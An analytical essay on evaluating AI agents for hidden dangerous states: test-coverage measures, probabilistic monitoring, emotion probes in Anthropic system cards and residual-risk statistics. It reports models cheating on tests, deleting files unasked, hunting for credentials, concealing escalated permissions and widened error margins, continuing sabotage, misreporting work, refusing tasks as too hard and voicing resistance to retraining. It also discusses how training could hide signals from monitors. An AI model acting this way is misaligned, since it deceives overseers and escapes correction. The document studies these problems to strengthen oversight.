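In *Deep Cruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) measured test coverage for recurrent networks, which keep a state between steps, by dividing the state space into cells and counting the cells that tests reached. They tested a speech-to-text system whose hidden state was a list of 2,048 numbers. They recorded this state while the system processed a fifth of its training data, found the three directions along which it varied most, and divided each direction into equal intervals to make a three-dimensional grid of cells.

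Let M be the set of cells that the training data reached and T the set that the tests reached. The basic state coverage is

|T ∩ M| / |M|,

which is the share of the cells reached in training that the tests also reached. Du and colleagues measured it for 100 recordings and again after 12 hours of automatically generating new tests that reached new cells:

| Intervals per direction | Cells reached in training | Coverage with 100 recordings | Coverage after 12 hours |
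|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

As with the maintenance agent, a finer grid gives a lower coverage figure for the same tests, so figures are comparable only if they use the same grid.

Basic state coverage excludes states that never occurred in training, so Du and colleagues define boundary coverage for cells outside M. They measure each outside cell's distance from M as the number of grid steps to the nearest cell in M. The k-step boundary coverage is the share of outside cells within k steps of M that the tests reach.

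An evaluator could apply both measures to an agent by using logs of its ordinary work in place of training data. Suppose the maintenance agent's strain is divided into ten cells, and ordinary use reached every cell below 0.5 and none above. Tests of the bad mode would then not count toward basic state coverage, which could reach 100 percent without any test of high strain. Five failures in a row would reach the two nearest cells outside the ordinary range, bringing two-step boundary coverage to 100 percent, even though the bad mode begins in the third cell.

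To see whether coverage was related to mistakes, Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that the system transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 altered versions, for example by adding noise or changing the speed. Versions with more transcription errors tended to pass through cells that differed more from those of the original. This is weak evidence that new cells reveal faults, because a stronger alteration could change the cells and also make the speech harder to transcribe. Du and colleagues tested only basic state coverage, so the experiment doesn't show whether boundary coverage is useful.

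Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, group similar states into clusters instead of using a fixed grid, which they argue can lose patterns in the network's states. They report that a network's accuracy in the areas the tests covered differed significantly from its overall accuracy. But clusters tend to form where recorded states are common, so a few dangerous states could end up in a large cluster of harmless ones. The evaluator would then count the whole cluster as covered after visiting only its harmless part.

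### A score with no fixed total

The state of a language-model agent includes free text, so nobody can list all its possible states. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, published in March, proposes a formula that needs no such list. An agent's state consists of its position in the workflow, variables such as counters and tool outputs, and a short code computed from the recent conversation. The tester chooses a rule that groups these detailed states into abstract ones. If the tests visit n distinct abstract states, state coverage is

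1 − exp(−n/λ),

where λ is the number of abstract states the tester expects for that kind of agent. If λ is 50, coverage is 63 percent after 50 states, 86 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 150.

The score always reaches 95 percent at n = 3λ, whether or not the agent has visited a dangerous state. Suppose the rule counts a new state whenever the maintenance agent works on a different server. An evaluator could test the agent on 150 servers, with the agent calm every time, and get a score of 95 percent. If the rule ignored strain and mode, reaching the bad mode wouldn't raise the score.

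The percentage is also hard to interpret. If the agent had exactly λ abstract states and the tests visited every one, coverage would be only 63 percent. If the tester halved λ, the same tests would score 86 percent. Bhardwaj acknowledges the problem that the tester has to run tests to estimate λ before using it to judge the tests.

AgentAssay's measure of path coverage handles an unknown total better than the state formula does. A path is a sequence of actions and tool calls. If the tests produce d distinct paths, of which f₁ occur once and f₂ occur twice, the estimated total number of paths is d + f₁²/(2f₂). With 40 distinct paths, including 10 seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimate is 50, so coverage is 80 percent. If the next run produces a new path, the estimate rises to 53.1 and coverage falls to 77 percent. This fall makes sense because a new path is evidence that others remain. In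 the state formula, every new state raises coverage, even when many new states suggest that the tester set λ far too low.

Bhardwaj proposes that test suites with higher coverage find more faults. The experiment cited as confirmation, in the same report, gives results for the amount of text, cost and response time of five models, but not for coverage and faults. In a later comparison of testing methods, the agents passed every test, so the comparison could not show whether coverage predicts failures. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

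### What developers' tests cover

Developers' test suites often leave state-dependent code untested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (October 2026), Xiong, Ge and colleagues examined ten popular open-source agents. They studied the program around the model, especially the parts whose behavior depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44 percent of the lines in those parts.

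The researchers then sampled 700 branch conditions, which determine the course of action a program takes. An example in the maintenance agent would be "strain is above 0.7". They counted a condition as fully covered if the tests produced every possible outcome, here both true and false. The tests fully covered 25.57 percent of the conditions, partly covered 24.57 percent and never reached the other 49.86 percent.

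Of the conditions that depended on agent context state, meaning information that builds up as the agent works, the tests fully covered 21.71 percent. (By coincidence, these conditions also made up 21.71 percent of the sample. The percentages correspond to 152 of the 700 conditions, 33 of them fully covered.) Some related categories did worse:

| Type of condition | Fully covered |
|---|---|
| Policy rules | 50.00% |
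| Details of a tool call | 43.42% |
| Agent context state | 21.71% |
| Sizes and thresholds | 18.69% |
| Recovery from errors | 17.65% |
| Coordination of the agent's work | 14.29% |

These categories overlap because the researchers classified each condition in several ways. Thresholds and error recovery are especially relevant to a state that builds up through failure. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they have a fixed format, whereas a test of accumulated state must recreate a believable history.

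These figures apply only to state that the surrounding program handles explicitly. If a model infers desperation from the text and starts cheating, the code may have no branch condition for that state, so a developer could cover every line without ever putting the model in it.

### Neuron coverage and noise

An evaluator could try neuron coverage for states inside a model. In its simplest form, this measure is the share of neurons (the network's basic units) whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven versions of it on transformers, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2.

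The experiment began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then made small changes to their letters or words. Some changes caused wrong answers, while others left the model's answer the same and served as noise. If coverage detects faults, adding the texts that caused errors should raise it much more than adding the noise.

On average, the erroneous texts added only 0.32 percent more coverage than noise did (0.28 percent in another passage). One criterion, similar to boundary coverage in *Deep Cruiser*, counts neurons whose output goes outside its range in training. In Llama 2 and similar models, noise raised coverage by this criterion by 21.6 percentage points, and erroneous texts raised it by 22.1. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to help much in finding faults.

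Coverage was much better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 cases, it correctly ranked a varied set of texts above sets made by slightly altering a few originals. In 30 of 33, it ranked a set with two categories above sets with only one. Coverage was less useful at low thresholds: at the lowest, the original 5,000 texts already activated essentially every neuron in BERT, leaving no room for the score to rise.

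Coverage also helped somewhat in generating tests. Random changes produced 1,589 errors per 10,000 new texts. When the researchers kept changing the texts that had raised any of three coverage measures, they got 2,045. The increase is 4.56 percentage points, as the abstract states. The introduction gives 3.35 percent, which doesn't match the results. In relative terms, the increase is 29 percent, which is worthwhile if the extra computation is small. Using the simplest measure alone produced only 1,604 errors.

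These experiments used older models and didn't involve moods. The method may also miss brief emotional states, because Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the whole text. An average could hide a short peak in Claude's "desperate" reading just before it cheated.

A more focused approach is to measure coverage along directions with a known meaning. *RACC* (2026) does this for safety tests of language models, using the kind of internal directions that other researchers use for steering. An evaluator could similarly divide Claude's "desperate" reading into ranges, take the reading just before each decision, and record which decisions the tests covered in each range. This would show gaps in testing a state known to affect blackmail and cheating, but not gaps in testing states for which nobody has found a direction.

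### Finding gaps and predicting faults

The best argument for coverage is that a test can't find a fault in code it never runs or a mode it never enters. The results from the ten agents fit this argument. Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the agents' code and counted how many the developers' tests detected. The agents rank in the same order by line coverage as by the share of faults detected, except that two neighboring agents swap places. The tests for the agent with the highest coverage ran 93 percent of its lines and detected 71 percent of the faults, while the tests for the agent with the lowest coverage ran 5 percent and detected 4 percent.

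The researchers also built a tool that writes tests for uncovered code. It found 122 faults in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Coverage alone doesn't explain this result, because the tool also helped the tests recreate realistic conditions. The tool was less effective on 250 past faults in the agents, detecting 43, but the best competing tool detected only 2.

The case against relying on coverage is that tests often run faulty code without detecting the fault. On average, the developers' tests detected 33.6 percent of the planted faults. They never ran the code containing about 38 percent of the faults, and they ran the code containing another 26 percent without detecting them. The suites therefore missed more than two in five of the faults whose code they ran. Similarly, a test might put the maintenance agent in its bad mode and give it a failing check,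 but examine only whether the update finished. The agent would pass by disabling the check and finishing the update.

Some measures don't depend on whether the agent behaved well. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which measures how thoroughly tests exercise an agent's written instructions, counts an instruction as covered whether the agent follows it or breaks it, so an agent could break every instruction and still have 100 percent coverage. This is reasonable for a measure of test effort, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a safety score.

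Low coverage is therefore good evidence that something remains untested, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the agent is safe. Evaluators should publish the list of untested items along with the percentage, because one untested combination may matter more than many tested ones. For agents, the list should probably concentrate on rules and restrictions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a shift from trying to cover every possible action to showing that tests have exercised an agent's declared workflow and restrictions under realistic conditions. For the maintenance agent, an evaluator could list three rules (report failing checks, stop when asked and keep the logs) and test each in both modes, for a total of six items.

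An evaluator can then plant faults to check whether the tests would detect a dangerous state. For example, the evaluator could make nine copies of the maintenance agent whose bad modes begin at strains of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Six failing checks in a row would expose the first six copies, because strain is 0.672 when the sixth check arrives. A seventh check would expose the copy with a threshold of 0.7. This method is more informative than counting cells because the tests have to detect the harmful action as well as reach the state. But all nine copies turn bad because of failures, so a suite that caught every one could still miss an agent that turns bad when users insult it.

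## Recognising a dangerous state from signals

In a test, an evaluator can set an agent's state and then check what it does, but in ordinary use a monitor has to infer the state from signals such as the agent's wording, its recent failures or a probe of its activations. Recognising a dangerous state involves three separate questions: which state the agent is in, whether that state is dangerous, and whether any known signal reveals it.

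An evaluator has to test separately whether a mode is dangerous and whether a signal reveals it. The first test is to induce the mode and watch what the agent does, and the second is to count how often the signal appears in that mode and outside it. An agent that curses in its notes after each failed step clearly reveals its mode, but it may still behave safely and report every failing check. The maintenance agent's bad mode is dangerous, but its closing message ("update installed") could be the same in both modes.

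Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a monitor that used other language models to rate the emotional tone of Mythos Preview's work. The monitor missed cases, reported by several users inside the company, in which copies of the model declared a task too difficult and refused to continue, even after some back and forth.

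### Updating a guess over time

A hidden Markov model is a standard tool for inferring a system's hidden mode from a series of signals. In the model, the system moves between modes with fixed probabilities, and the probability of each signal depends on the current mode.

Suppose an agent spends 1 percent of its steps in a bad mode and the rest in a normal one. A warning sign, such as an outburst in its notes, appears in 50 percent of bad steps and 5 percent of normal ones. Before any sign appears, the odds of the bad mode are 1 to 99. The sign is ten times as likely in the bad mode, so seeing it raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. A second independent sign raises them to 100 to 99, or about 50 percent.

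Two signs are independent if, within either mode, one doesn't make the other more likely. Two exclamations in the same outburst aren't independent. If the second always follows the first in both modes, seeing it leaves the probability at 9 percent.

The calculation so far assumes that the mode stays the same between signs. Suppose instead that the agent enters the bad mode with probability 0.001 at each normal step and leaves it with probability 0.099 at each bad step. It still spends 1 percent of its steps there, about ten at a time. If p is the probability of the bad mode after one step, the probability before the next signal arrives is

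p′ = 0.901p + 0.001(1 − p).

The monitor then multiplies the odds as before. A step without the sign is also evidence, because half of bad steps lack it, compared with 95 percent of normal ones. Its absence therefore multiplies the odds by 0.53.

| Step | Does the sign appear? | Probability of the bad mode |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1% |
| 1 | yes | 9% |
| 2 | yes | 48% |
| 3 | no | 28% |
| 4 | no | 15% |
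| 5 | no | 8% |

An investigator who reads the log afterwards can also use later signals to judge earlier steps. The sign at step 2 raises the estimate for step 1 from 9 to 48 percent, because bad modes tend to last.

The figures of 50 and 5 percent have to come from runs in which the evaluator knows the mode, for example because they set it. The model also divides all the probability among the listed modes. If the agent has an unlisted third mode, the monitor will classify it as one of the other two.

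The maintenance agent's failures determine when it enters the bad mode, so a fixed chance of entry describes it poorly. A monitor that counted failures would do much better than one that only watched for outbursts. If nobody knows an agent's update rule, the evaluator can model the chance of a bad mode as rising with the number of recent failures and estimate that relationship from staged histories.

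### Rare states and false alarms

Even a good probe gives mostly false alarms when the state it detects is rare. Suppose an agent is in a dangerous state in 0.1 percent of its steps, and a probe fires in 95 percent of those steps and 1 percent of all others. In a million steps, the probe fires in 950 of the 1,000 dangerous steps and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are correct.

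The same probe would look excellent in a test suite where half the steps were dangerous, because 99 percent of its alarms would be right. An evaluator should therefore report how often a probe fires in each mode, not just the share of its alarms that were right in the test.

States can be far more common in tests than in use. Anthropic found that 7.6 percent of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated audits showed signs that the model recognized it was in an evaluation, compared with roughly 0.3 percent of about 2,700 turns sampled from real coding sessions. Strong negative emotion appeared in at most 0.01 percent of cases in training and deployment. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms from the probe in the example would be correct.

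Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would make about half of the alarms correct. Keeping the 1 percent rate but requiring a second, independent probe with the same error rates to agree would make about 90 percent correct, but two probes that read the same activations may well raise false alarms on the same text. Anthropic combined two noisy methods when it searched for evaluation awareness. The methods agreed only weakly overall, and Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both flagged.

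How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If only about one alarm in eleven were right, that would be tolerable when an alarm just prompted a closer look, but not when it shut the agent down. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used a first stage of the more tolerable kind, which took little compute. It sampled transcripts and flagged those whose highest reading on a worrying feature reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. By design, this rule flags about one in a hundred transcripts that resemble the comparison set, even if nothing is wrong. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups with an ordinary explanation, such as a model reading a text about deception. People read the most concerning of the rest.

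This procedure finds cases worth studying, but it can't be used to count the dangerous cases it misses, because nobody reads the transcripts it doesn't flag. In the example of a million steps, the probe misses 50 dangerous ones, so a reviewer measuring the misses directly would have to read about 20,000 unflagged steps to find one.

### Desperation before cheating, calm before destruction

The Mythos Preview card reports two sets of emotion readings that point in opposite directions. The researchers built the emotion vectors the same way as for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

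The readings rose when the model kept failing. In one transcript, it had to prove an inequality that can't be proved as stated. Its "desperate" reading rose as its attempts failed and stayed high while it said it was giving up but kept trying. The reading fell when the model settled on a trivial special case with some variables set to zero, then jumped again when it briefly doubted that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

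In another transcript, a broken tool returned no output 847 times in a row. "Frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" rose slowly as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, and "sorry" rose while it drafted its apology. Anthropic also reports that in some cases desperation rose before the model cheated on a task's tests and fell afterwards. The card describes only correlations for these episodes, and the broken-tool case shows that an honest admission of failure can also follow a high reading.

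The other readings concern destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had acted destructively, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Likewise, in unsteered sessions, readings for positive emotions were higher and those for negative emotions lower before destructive steps than at similar moments when the model stopped to think.

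Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and consider the risks. This would be compatible with the earlier Sonnet 4.5 results, in which calm reduced cheating and blackmail, because a model facing an impossible task has already had time to think, but a model about to delete the wrong files may only need to pause.

A high desperation reading can be evidence for one type of harm and against another. Suppose it appears in 10 percent of ordinary steps, 40 percent of steps before cheating and 5 percent of steps before destruction. A high reading then multiplies the odds of cheating, relative to an ordinary step, by four and halves the odds of destruction. If the evaluator grouped the two harms together and they were equally common, a high reading would appear in 22.5 percent of steps before harm. The monitor would then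 underestimate the risk of cheating after a high reading and wrongly treat the reading as a sign of destruction.

A reading can also rise because the model has noticed the danger. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Strongly raising a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this searching, because the model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Lowering the feature also reduced the searching, because the model never considered the risky method. Stopping the agent at every high reading could therefore interrupt it when it was about to refuse.

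### Probes in later system cards

By June 2026, Anthropic was using emotion probes more widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that probes for emotions, dishonesty, cheating and other concerns ran on every transcript for most of the later stage of training. A "feeling bored" probe unexpectedly flagged a coding agent that had found the finished solution in the project's history and used it without telling the user. Few evaluators would have chosen boredom as a sign of cheating, so monitoring many emotions can catch misconduct that a smaller, hand-picked set would miss, though each extra probe also adds false alarms.

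The card gives several reasons not to treat the probes as a direct reading of a mood. Anthropic compared them with Mythos 5's own ratings of how it felt about its circumstances. Even the strongest correlations were weak, between 0.3 and 0.4, so the probes and ratings shared at most about 16 percent of their variance. The readings also became more positive when a question began by saying it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A monitor that compares readings from differently worded prompts could therefore register a change of wording as a change of state.

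Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) analyses the model's internals with a tool that turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. The card's table of contents lists no section on emotion probes. In one coding session, the model had no way to run code but wrote that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The tool described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. Such a tool can describe states that nobody thought to build a probe for, although Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be made up. The researchers mostly applied it to transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so these results don't show how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

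The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 came closer to separating a state's presence from its effect. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card scores internal states from 1 to 10, and a transcript gets 6 or more only if the readouts connect the state to something the model does. For awareness of being tested, 43 percent of audit transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior. A judge's opinion that a state shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment in which changing the state changes the choice.

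### Emotions or situations

The opposite findings in the Mythos Preview card prompted Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, to question whether the vectors represent emotions at all. The paper compares two hypotheses. The first is that emotion-like internal states drive the model's behavior. The second is that the model represents the structure of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences can be undone, and then continues in the way that suits that situation. People describe someone who has run out of options as desperate, so a vector built from stories about desperation would partly detect a lack of options.

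The emotion vectors would then capture only part of a richer structure. Anthropic reports a similarity of only 0.13 between the "unsafe and risky code" feature and the emotion vectors closest to it. A change of 10 units along the feature would move those emotion readings by only 1.3. A change at right angles to all 171 emotion vectors wouldn't move any of the readings, however large or dangerous it was.

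Peiris argues that the situational hypothesis explains the findings with one mechanism. Desperation falls when the model finds a way forward, even an illegitimate one, because it is no longer in a situation without options. Confident, capable action tends to have a positive tone in human writing, so positive readings precede destructive steps. Steering towards paranoia, an emotion, has the same effect as steering towards a perfectionist personality, which makes sense if both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

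Some of Peiris's argument is less convincing. Peiris treats satisfaction with an incorrect proof as an anomaly for the emotion hypothesis, but people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused cheating, steering towards it should have made the model's text look desperate, and it didn't. But a cause of an action need not show in the wording. Peiris later reverses the result of Sofroniew and colleagues by writing that desperation steering changed the model's tone but not its behavior. In their experiment, cheating rose and the tone stayed composed.

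The best reply in defence of the emotion hypothesis is that emotions are partly judgments about situations. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, each basic emotion begins when a plan's prospects change, so a desperation signal should fall when a plan appears. The hypothesis also allows negative emotions to have different effects, since fear can make a person careful while desperation makes them reckless. Peiris anticipates part of this reply and fairly objects that it makes the hypothesis hard to falsify. But the situational hypothesis is just as hard to falsify until someone lists the situations in advance and predicts what the model will do in each.

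Peiris proposes to settle the question using two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to a task, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. The card reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but gives no emotion readings for either episode. If the emotion readings were flat while the concealment features were active, emotion probes couldn't detect the dangerous structure. If the readings rose and fell with the concealment features, the emotion hypothesis would be better supported.

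Peiris also suggests checking whether, on impossible tasks, features for cheating become active before desperation rises. If they do, or if both appear together, Peiris would conclude that desperation accompanies the cheating but doesn't cause it.

Flat readings would answer the practical question, since a monitor based on emotions would have missed two serious deceptions. They wouldn't show that desperation plays no part in cheating, because concealment and cheating may have different causes. The order in which two signals appear doesn't establish causation either. A stronger experiment would separate the emotion from the situation, for example by steering towards "desperate" when an honest solution is readily available, and away from it when none exists. If cheating depended on whether an honest solution existed, regardless of the steering, that would strongly support the situational hypothesis.

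The Mythos 5 card partly follows the suggestion to use different tools on the same episode by giving both probe alarms and readouts in words for a few transcripts. But in the cases involving boredom and anxiety, researchers looked at the transcript because an emotion probe had fired, so those cases can't be used to estimate how often the probes don't fire during a deception.

### What a calm reading rules out

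Whichever hypothesis is right, a calm reading is evidence only against states that the probe would have detected. Suppose an agent has three dangerous states, each present in 0.1 percent of steps, and a desperation probe that fires in 1 percent of harmless steps. The detection rates here are invented, but follow the pattern of the Mythos Preview findings and assume that Peiris is right about concealment:

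| Dangerous state | How often the probe fires in it | Probability before the reading | Probability after a calm reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperation | 95% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Careless confidence | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.101% |
| Concealment | 1% | 0.1% | 0.100% |

The calm reading makes desperation about twenty times less likely, slightly raises the probability of careless confidence, and does not change the probability of concealment. Although the probe almost never misses desperation, the total risk falls by less than a third, from 0.3 percent to about 0.21 percent.

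The reading also applies only to the moment the monitor takes it, because Claude's emotion readings change with the text. If evaluators have measured how often the probe misses desperation in similar work, they can reasonably conclude that the agent probably isn't desperate at that moment. To conclude that the agent is safe, they would also need to know that no other state is dangerous.

### Training a model to hide the signs

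Developers may want to train a model not to sound frustrated or desperate, since users dislike it. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that this might hide the state without removing it. If the training rewards only calm text, a model gets the same reward whether it becomes less desperate or only stops writing about it.

In the hidden Markov example, an outburst was ten times as likely in the bad mode as in the other mode. If training made outbursts equally rare in both modes, seeing two would leave the probability of the bad mode at 1 percent instead of raising it to about 50 percent. The agent would be as dangerous as before and harder to monitor. Reviewers would also lose signs that take no extra work to collect, such as the code comment "This is getting desperate", which Mythos Preview wrote while struggling with its broken tool.

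Some evidence suggests that text and internal readings can differ. Anthropic compared emotion probe readings with another model's ratings of the emotion in Mythos Preview's answers and found correlations from 0.18 to 0.46. The other model rated one answer low in distress, while the depression reading was two standard deviations above average. Such gaps occurred mostly in answers that described an emotion without expressing it, so the probe may have been reacting to the subject matter.

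Mythos 5 is a more worrying example. When an auditor asked whether it would consent to retraining, it calmly declined and ruled out sabotage, but the readouts of its activations included references to resisting an unjust shutdown and weighing sabotage. Anthropic cautions that those ideas may have come from the conversation, which was about the model's autonomy. It found no matching behavior, and no clear case of suppression where the model's self-ratings differed most from its emotion readings.

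Calmer text might even reduce the state itself, because a model that doesn't write "I'm stuck, this is hopeless" later has less despair in its context. This could help explain why newer Claude models, unlike Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, don't become more and more distressed when a user keeps criticizing them. But the failures stay in the context, so the model could still rebuild a desperate state from them.

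A developer could test this by giving the model the same series of failures before and after the training, then comparing its text, its emotion readings and how often it cheats. If only the text became calmer, the training hid the state. If the readings fell too but the model cheated just as often, either the probe no longer detects the state or something else causes the cheating.

Training directly on the probe's readings would create the same problem, because a model could learn to be desperate in a way the probe misses. Anthropic reports that it never used the readings as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, though it sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring had revealed. Fixing a faulty task is sensible, but a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the probe stops detecting desperation could still end up selecting a model whose desperation it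 misses. The developer could guard against this by using some probes only to check the finished model.

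## How much assurance a clean test result gives

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a harmful action. If the runs are independent and resemble ordinary use, the result puts an upper limit on how often the agent misbehaves. An agent that fails at rate p gets through n runs cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

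If 3,000 test runs produce no harmful actions, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is about 0.1 percent. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. Whether 0.1 percent is low enough depends on how serious the harm is, since that rate would mean about 1,000 harmful actions in a million tasks.

An evaluator who wants to conclude that the agent is safe to deploy also needs five premises:

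1. The evaluator knows which modes matter.
2. The tests put the agent in each of those modes.
3. The agent completed enough runs in each.
4. In deployment, the agent enters each mode no more often than the evaluator assumed.
5. Later updates add no new modes.

A hidden state can make any of these false without causing a test to fail. (The argument also assumes that the tests would detect a harmful action, which an evaluator can check by planting faults.)

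### Modes that nobody has listed

Vaandrager and Melse show that no finite set of tests rules out every faulty system without an assumption about the faults, so the evaluator can't prove that the list of modes is complete. But the evaluator can estimate how often the agent would enter a state that didn't appear in the tests.

The standard method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next run enters a new state by dividing the number of states that appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 states appeared once in 1,000 runs, the chance is about 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. The reasoning is that any of the 1,000 runs could have come last, and its state would then have been new only if none of the other 999 runs had entered it, which is true of 12 runs.

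The 1.2 percent is a share of runs, so it could come from one unseen state or from hundreds of very rare ones. It is also uncertain, and if five other states each appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the 95 percent upper limit at about 2 percent.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate to software testing, specifically to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to crash it. Böhme compares the tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. The species correspond to the program's paths, the different routes that inputs take through its code.

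In Böhme's example, a fuzzer ran on an image-processing library for 24 hours without causing a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up only once, so the estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of such paths had fallen to 95 and the estimated chance to about 8 in ten million. Since a crash would count as a new path, Böhme uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one, and calls it the residual risk.

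For crashes alone, the 3/n formula gives a much lower bound. With no crashes in 124.8 million independent inputs, the upper bound on the crash rate is about 2 in a hundred million, roughly thirty times lower than the Good-Turing figure. Good-Turing estimates how much behavior is new, whether or not it is harmful. For an agent with 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent, while the 1.2 percent is the estimated rate at which it would enter a state that was never tested. The second figure matters if deployment could make those states more common.

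The estimate depends on how the evaluator tells states apart. Böhme's tools identify each path automatically, but an agent's evaluator has to choose the labels, for example by combining the task with a range of readings on a "desperate" probe. If the labels leave out mood, a desperate run and a calm run of the same task count as the same state, and the evaluator can't tell from the estimate that desperation is new.

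Good-Turing also assumes that the runs are random draws, but fuzzers break this assumption by building new inputs from earlier ones that worked well. Böhme found that the estimates still performed reasonably well, with some exceptions. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had exercised 70.5 percent of the library's statements, and a related formula predicted 71.7 percent at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3 percent, and Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive choices.

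Evaluators adapt their tests too when they follow up suspicious behavior, so they should keep a separate set of random runs for this estimate. They may also be tempted to stop when the estimate looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimate that remains valid when testers use interim results to decide when to stop.

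### Tests that never reach a known mode

An evaluator may know about a mode and still fail to test it. Suppose every step of the maintenance agent's work is a check that fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. The agent enters its bad mode after six failures in a row from a fresh start, which happens in 0.2⁶, or 0.0064 percent, of six-step tests. The chance that 10,000 such tests include at least one is

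1 − (1 − 0.000064)^10,000 ≈ 47 percent.

Even then, the evaluator would see nothing wrong, because the test ends before the seventh check, which is the first one the agent would disable. With 10,000 seven-step tests, the evaluator would have only a 12 percent chance of seeing the fault. A 95 percent chance would require about 234,000 tests.

Restarting the agent makes the bad mode look rarer than it would be in continuous use. If one agent took all 60,000 steps of the 10,000 six-step tests without a restart, it would meet six failures in a row about three times on average. At one step per minute, the first such streak would take about two weeks on average. Some other patterns of failure also push the strain above 0.7, so the agent could enter the bad mode sooner.

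The best evidence that tests reached a mode is a history chosen to produce that mode, together with a reading that confirms the agent entered it. A single run of seven staged failures is certain to expose the maintenance agent's fault. A language model needs many runs from each history, but the evaluator can still choose the histories. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran continuation tests that measured whether models carried on with sabotage attempts. Tests that always start from a clean history can't measure that behavior. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

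### Too few runs in one mode

Suppose that only 15 of the 3,000 clean runs, or half a percent, took place in the agent's bad mode. The upper bound on the failure rate within that mode is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18 percent. If the agent spends 10 percent of its time in that mode during deployment, failures there could produce an overall failure rate of 1.8 percent, eighteen times the 0.1 percent bound calculated from all 3,000 runs. The 0.1 percent bound was correct for the mix of modes in the tests.

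More runs in the bad mode help quickly:

| Clean runs in the bad mode | Upper bound within it | Overall rate this allows at 1% of use | Overall rate this allows at 10% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.05% | 0.49% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The evaluator can take these extra runs from the normal mode without increasing the total number of runs. Moving 285 runs to the bad mode lowers its bound from 18 to 1 percent and raises the normal mode's bound only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent.

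The formula applies to independent runs, so repeats of the same script may add less assurance than new scripts would. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 100 scripts with three repeats each. If the script almost entirely determines what the agent does, the evaluator has about 100 independent results, and the bound is 3 percent rather than 1 percent.

### When deployment differs from the tests

The calculation for the bad mode required a guess that the agent spends 10 percent of its time in that mode during deployment. Such guesses can be badly wrong even when the evaluator knows the average failure rate.

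In deployment, failures often come in clusters, because a broken network can make every step fail until someone repairs it. Suppose that 20 percent of the maintenance agent's steps still fail overall, but the chance of a failure right after another failure is 70 percent. The chance that six steps in a row fail is now 0.2 × 0.7⁵, or 3.4 percent. That is more than 500 times the figure for independent failures with the same average failure rate.

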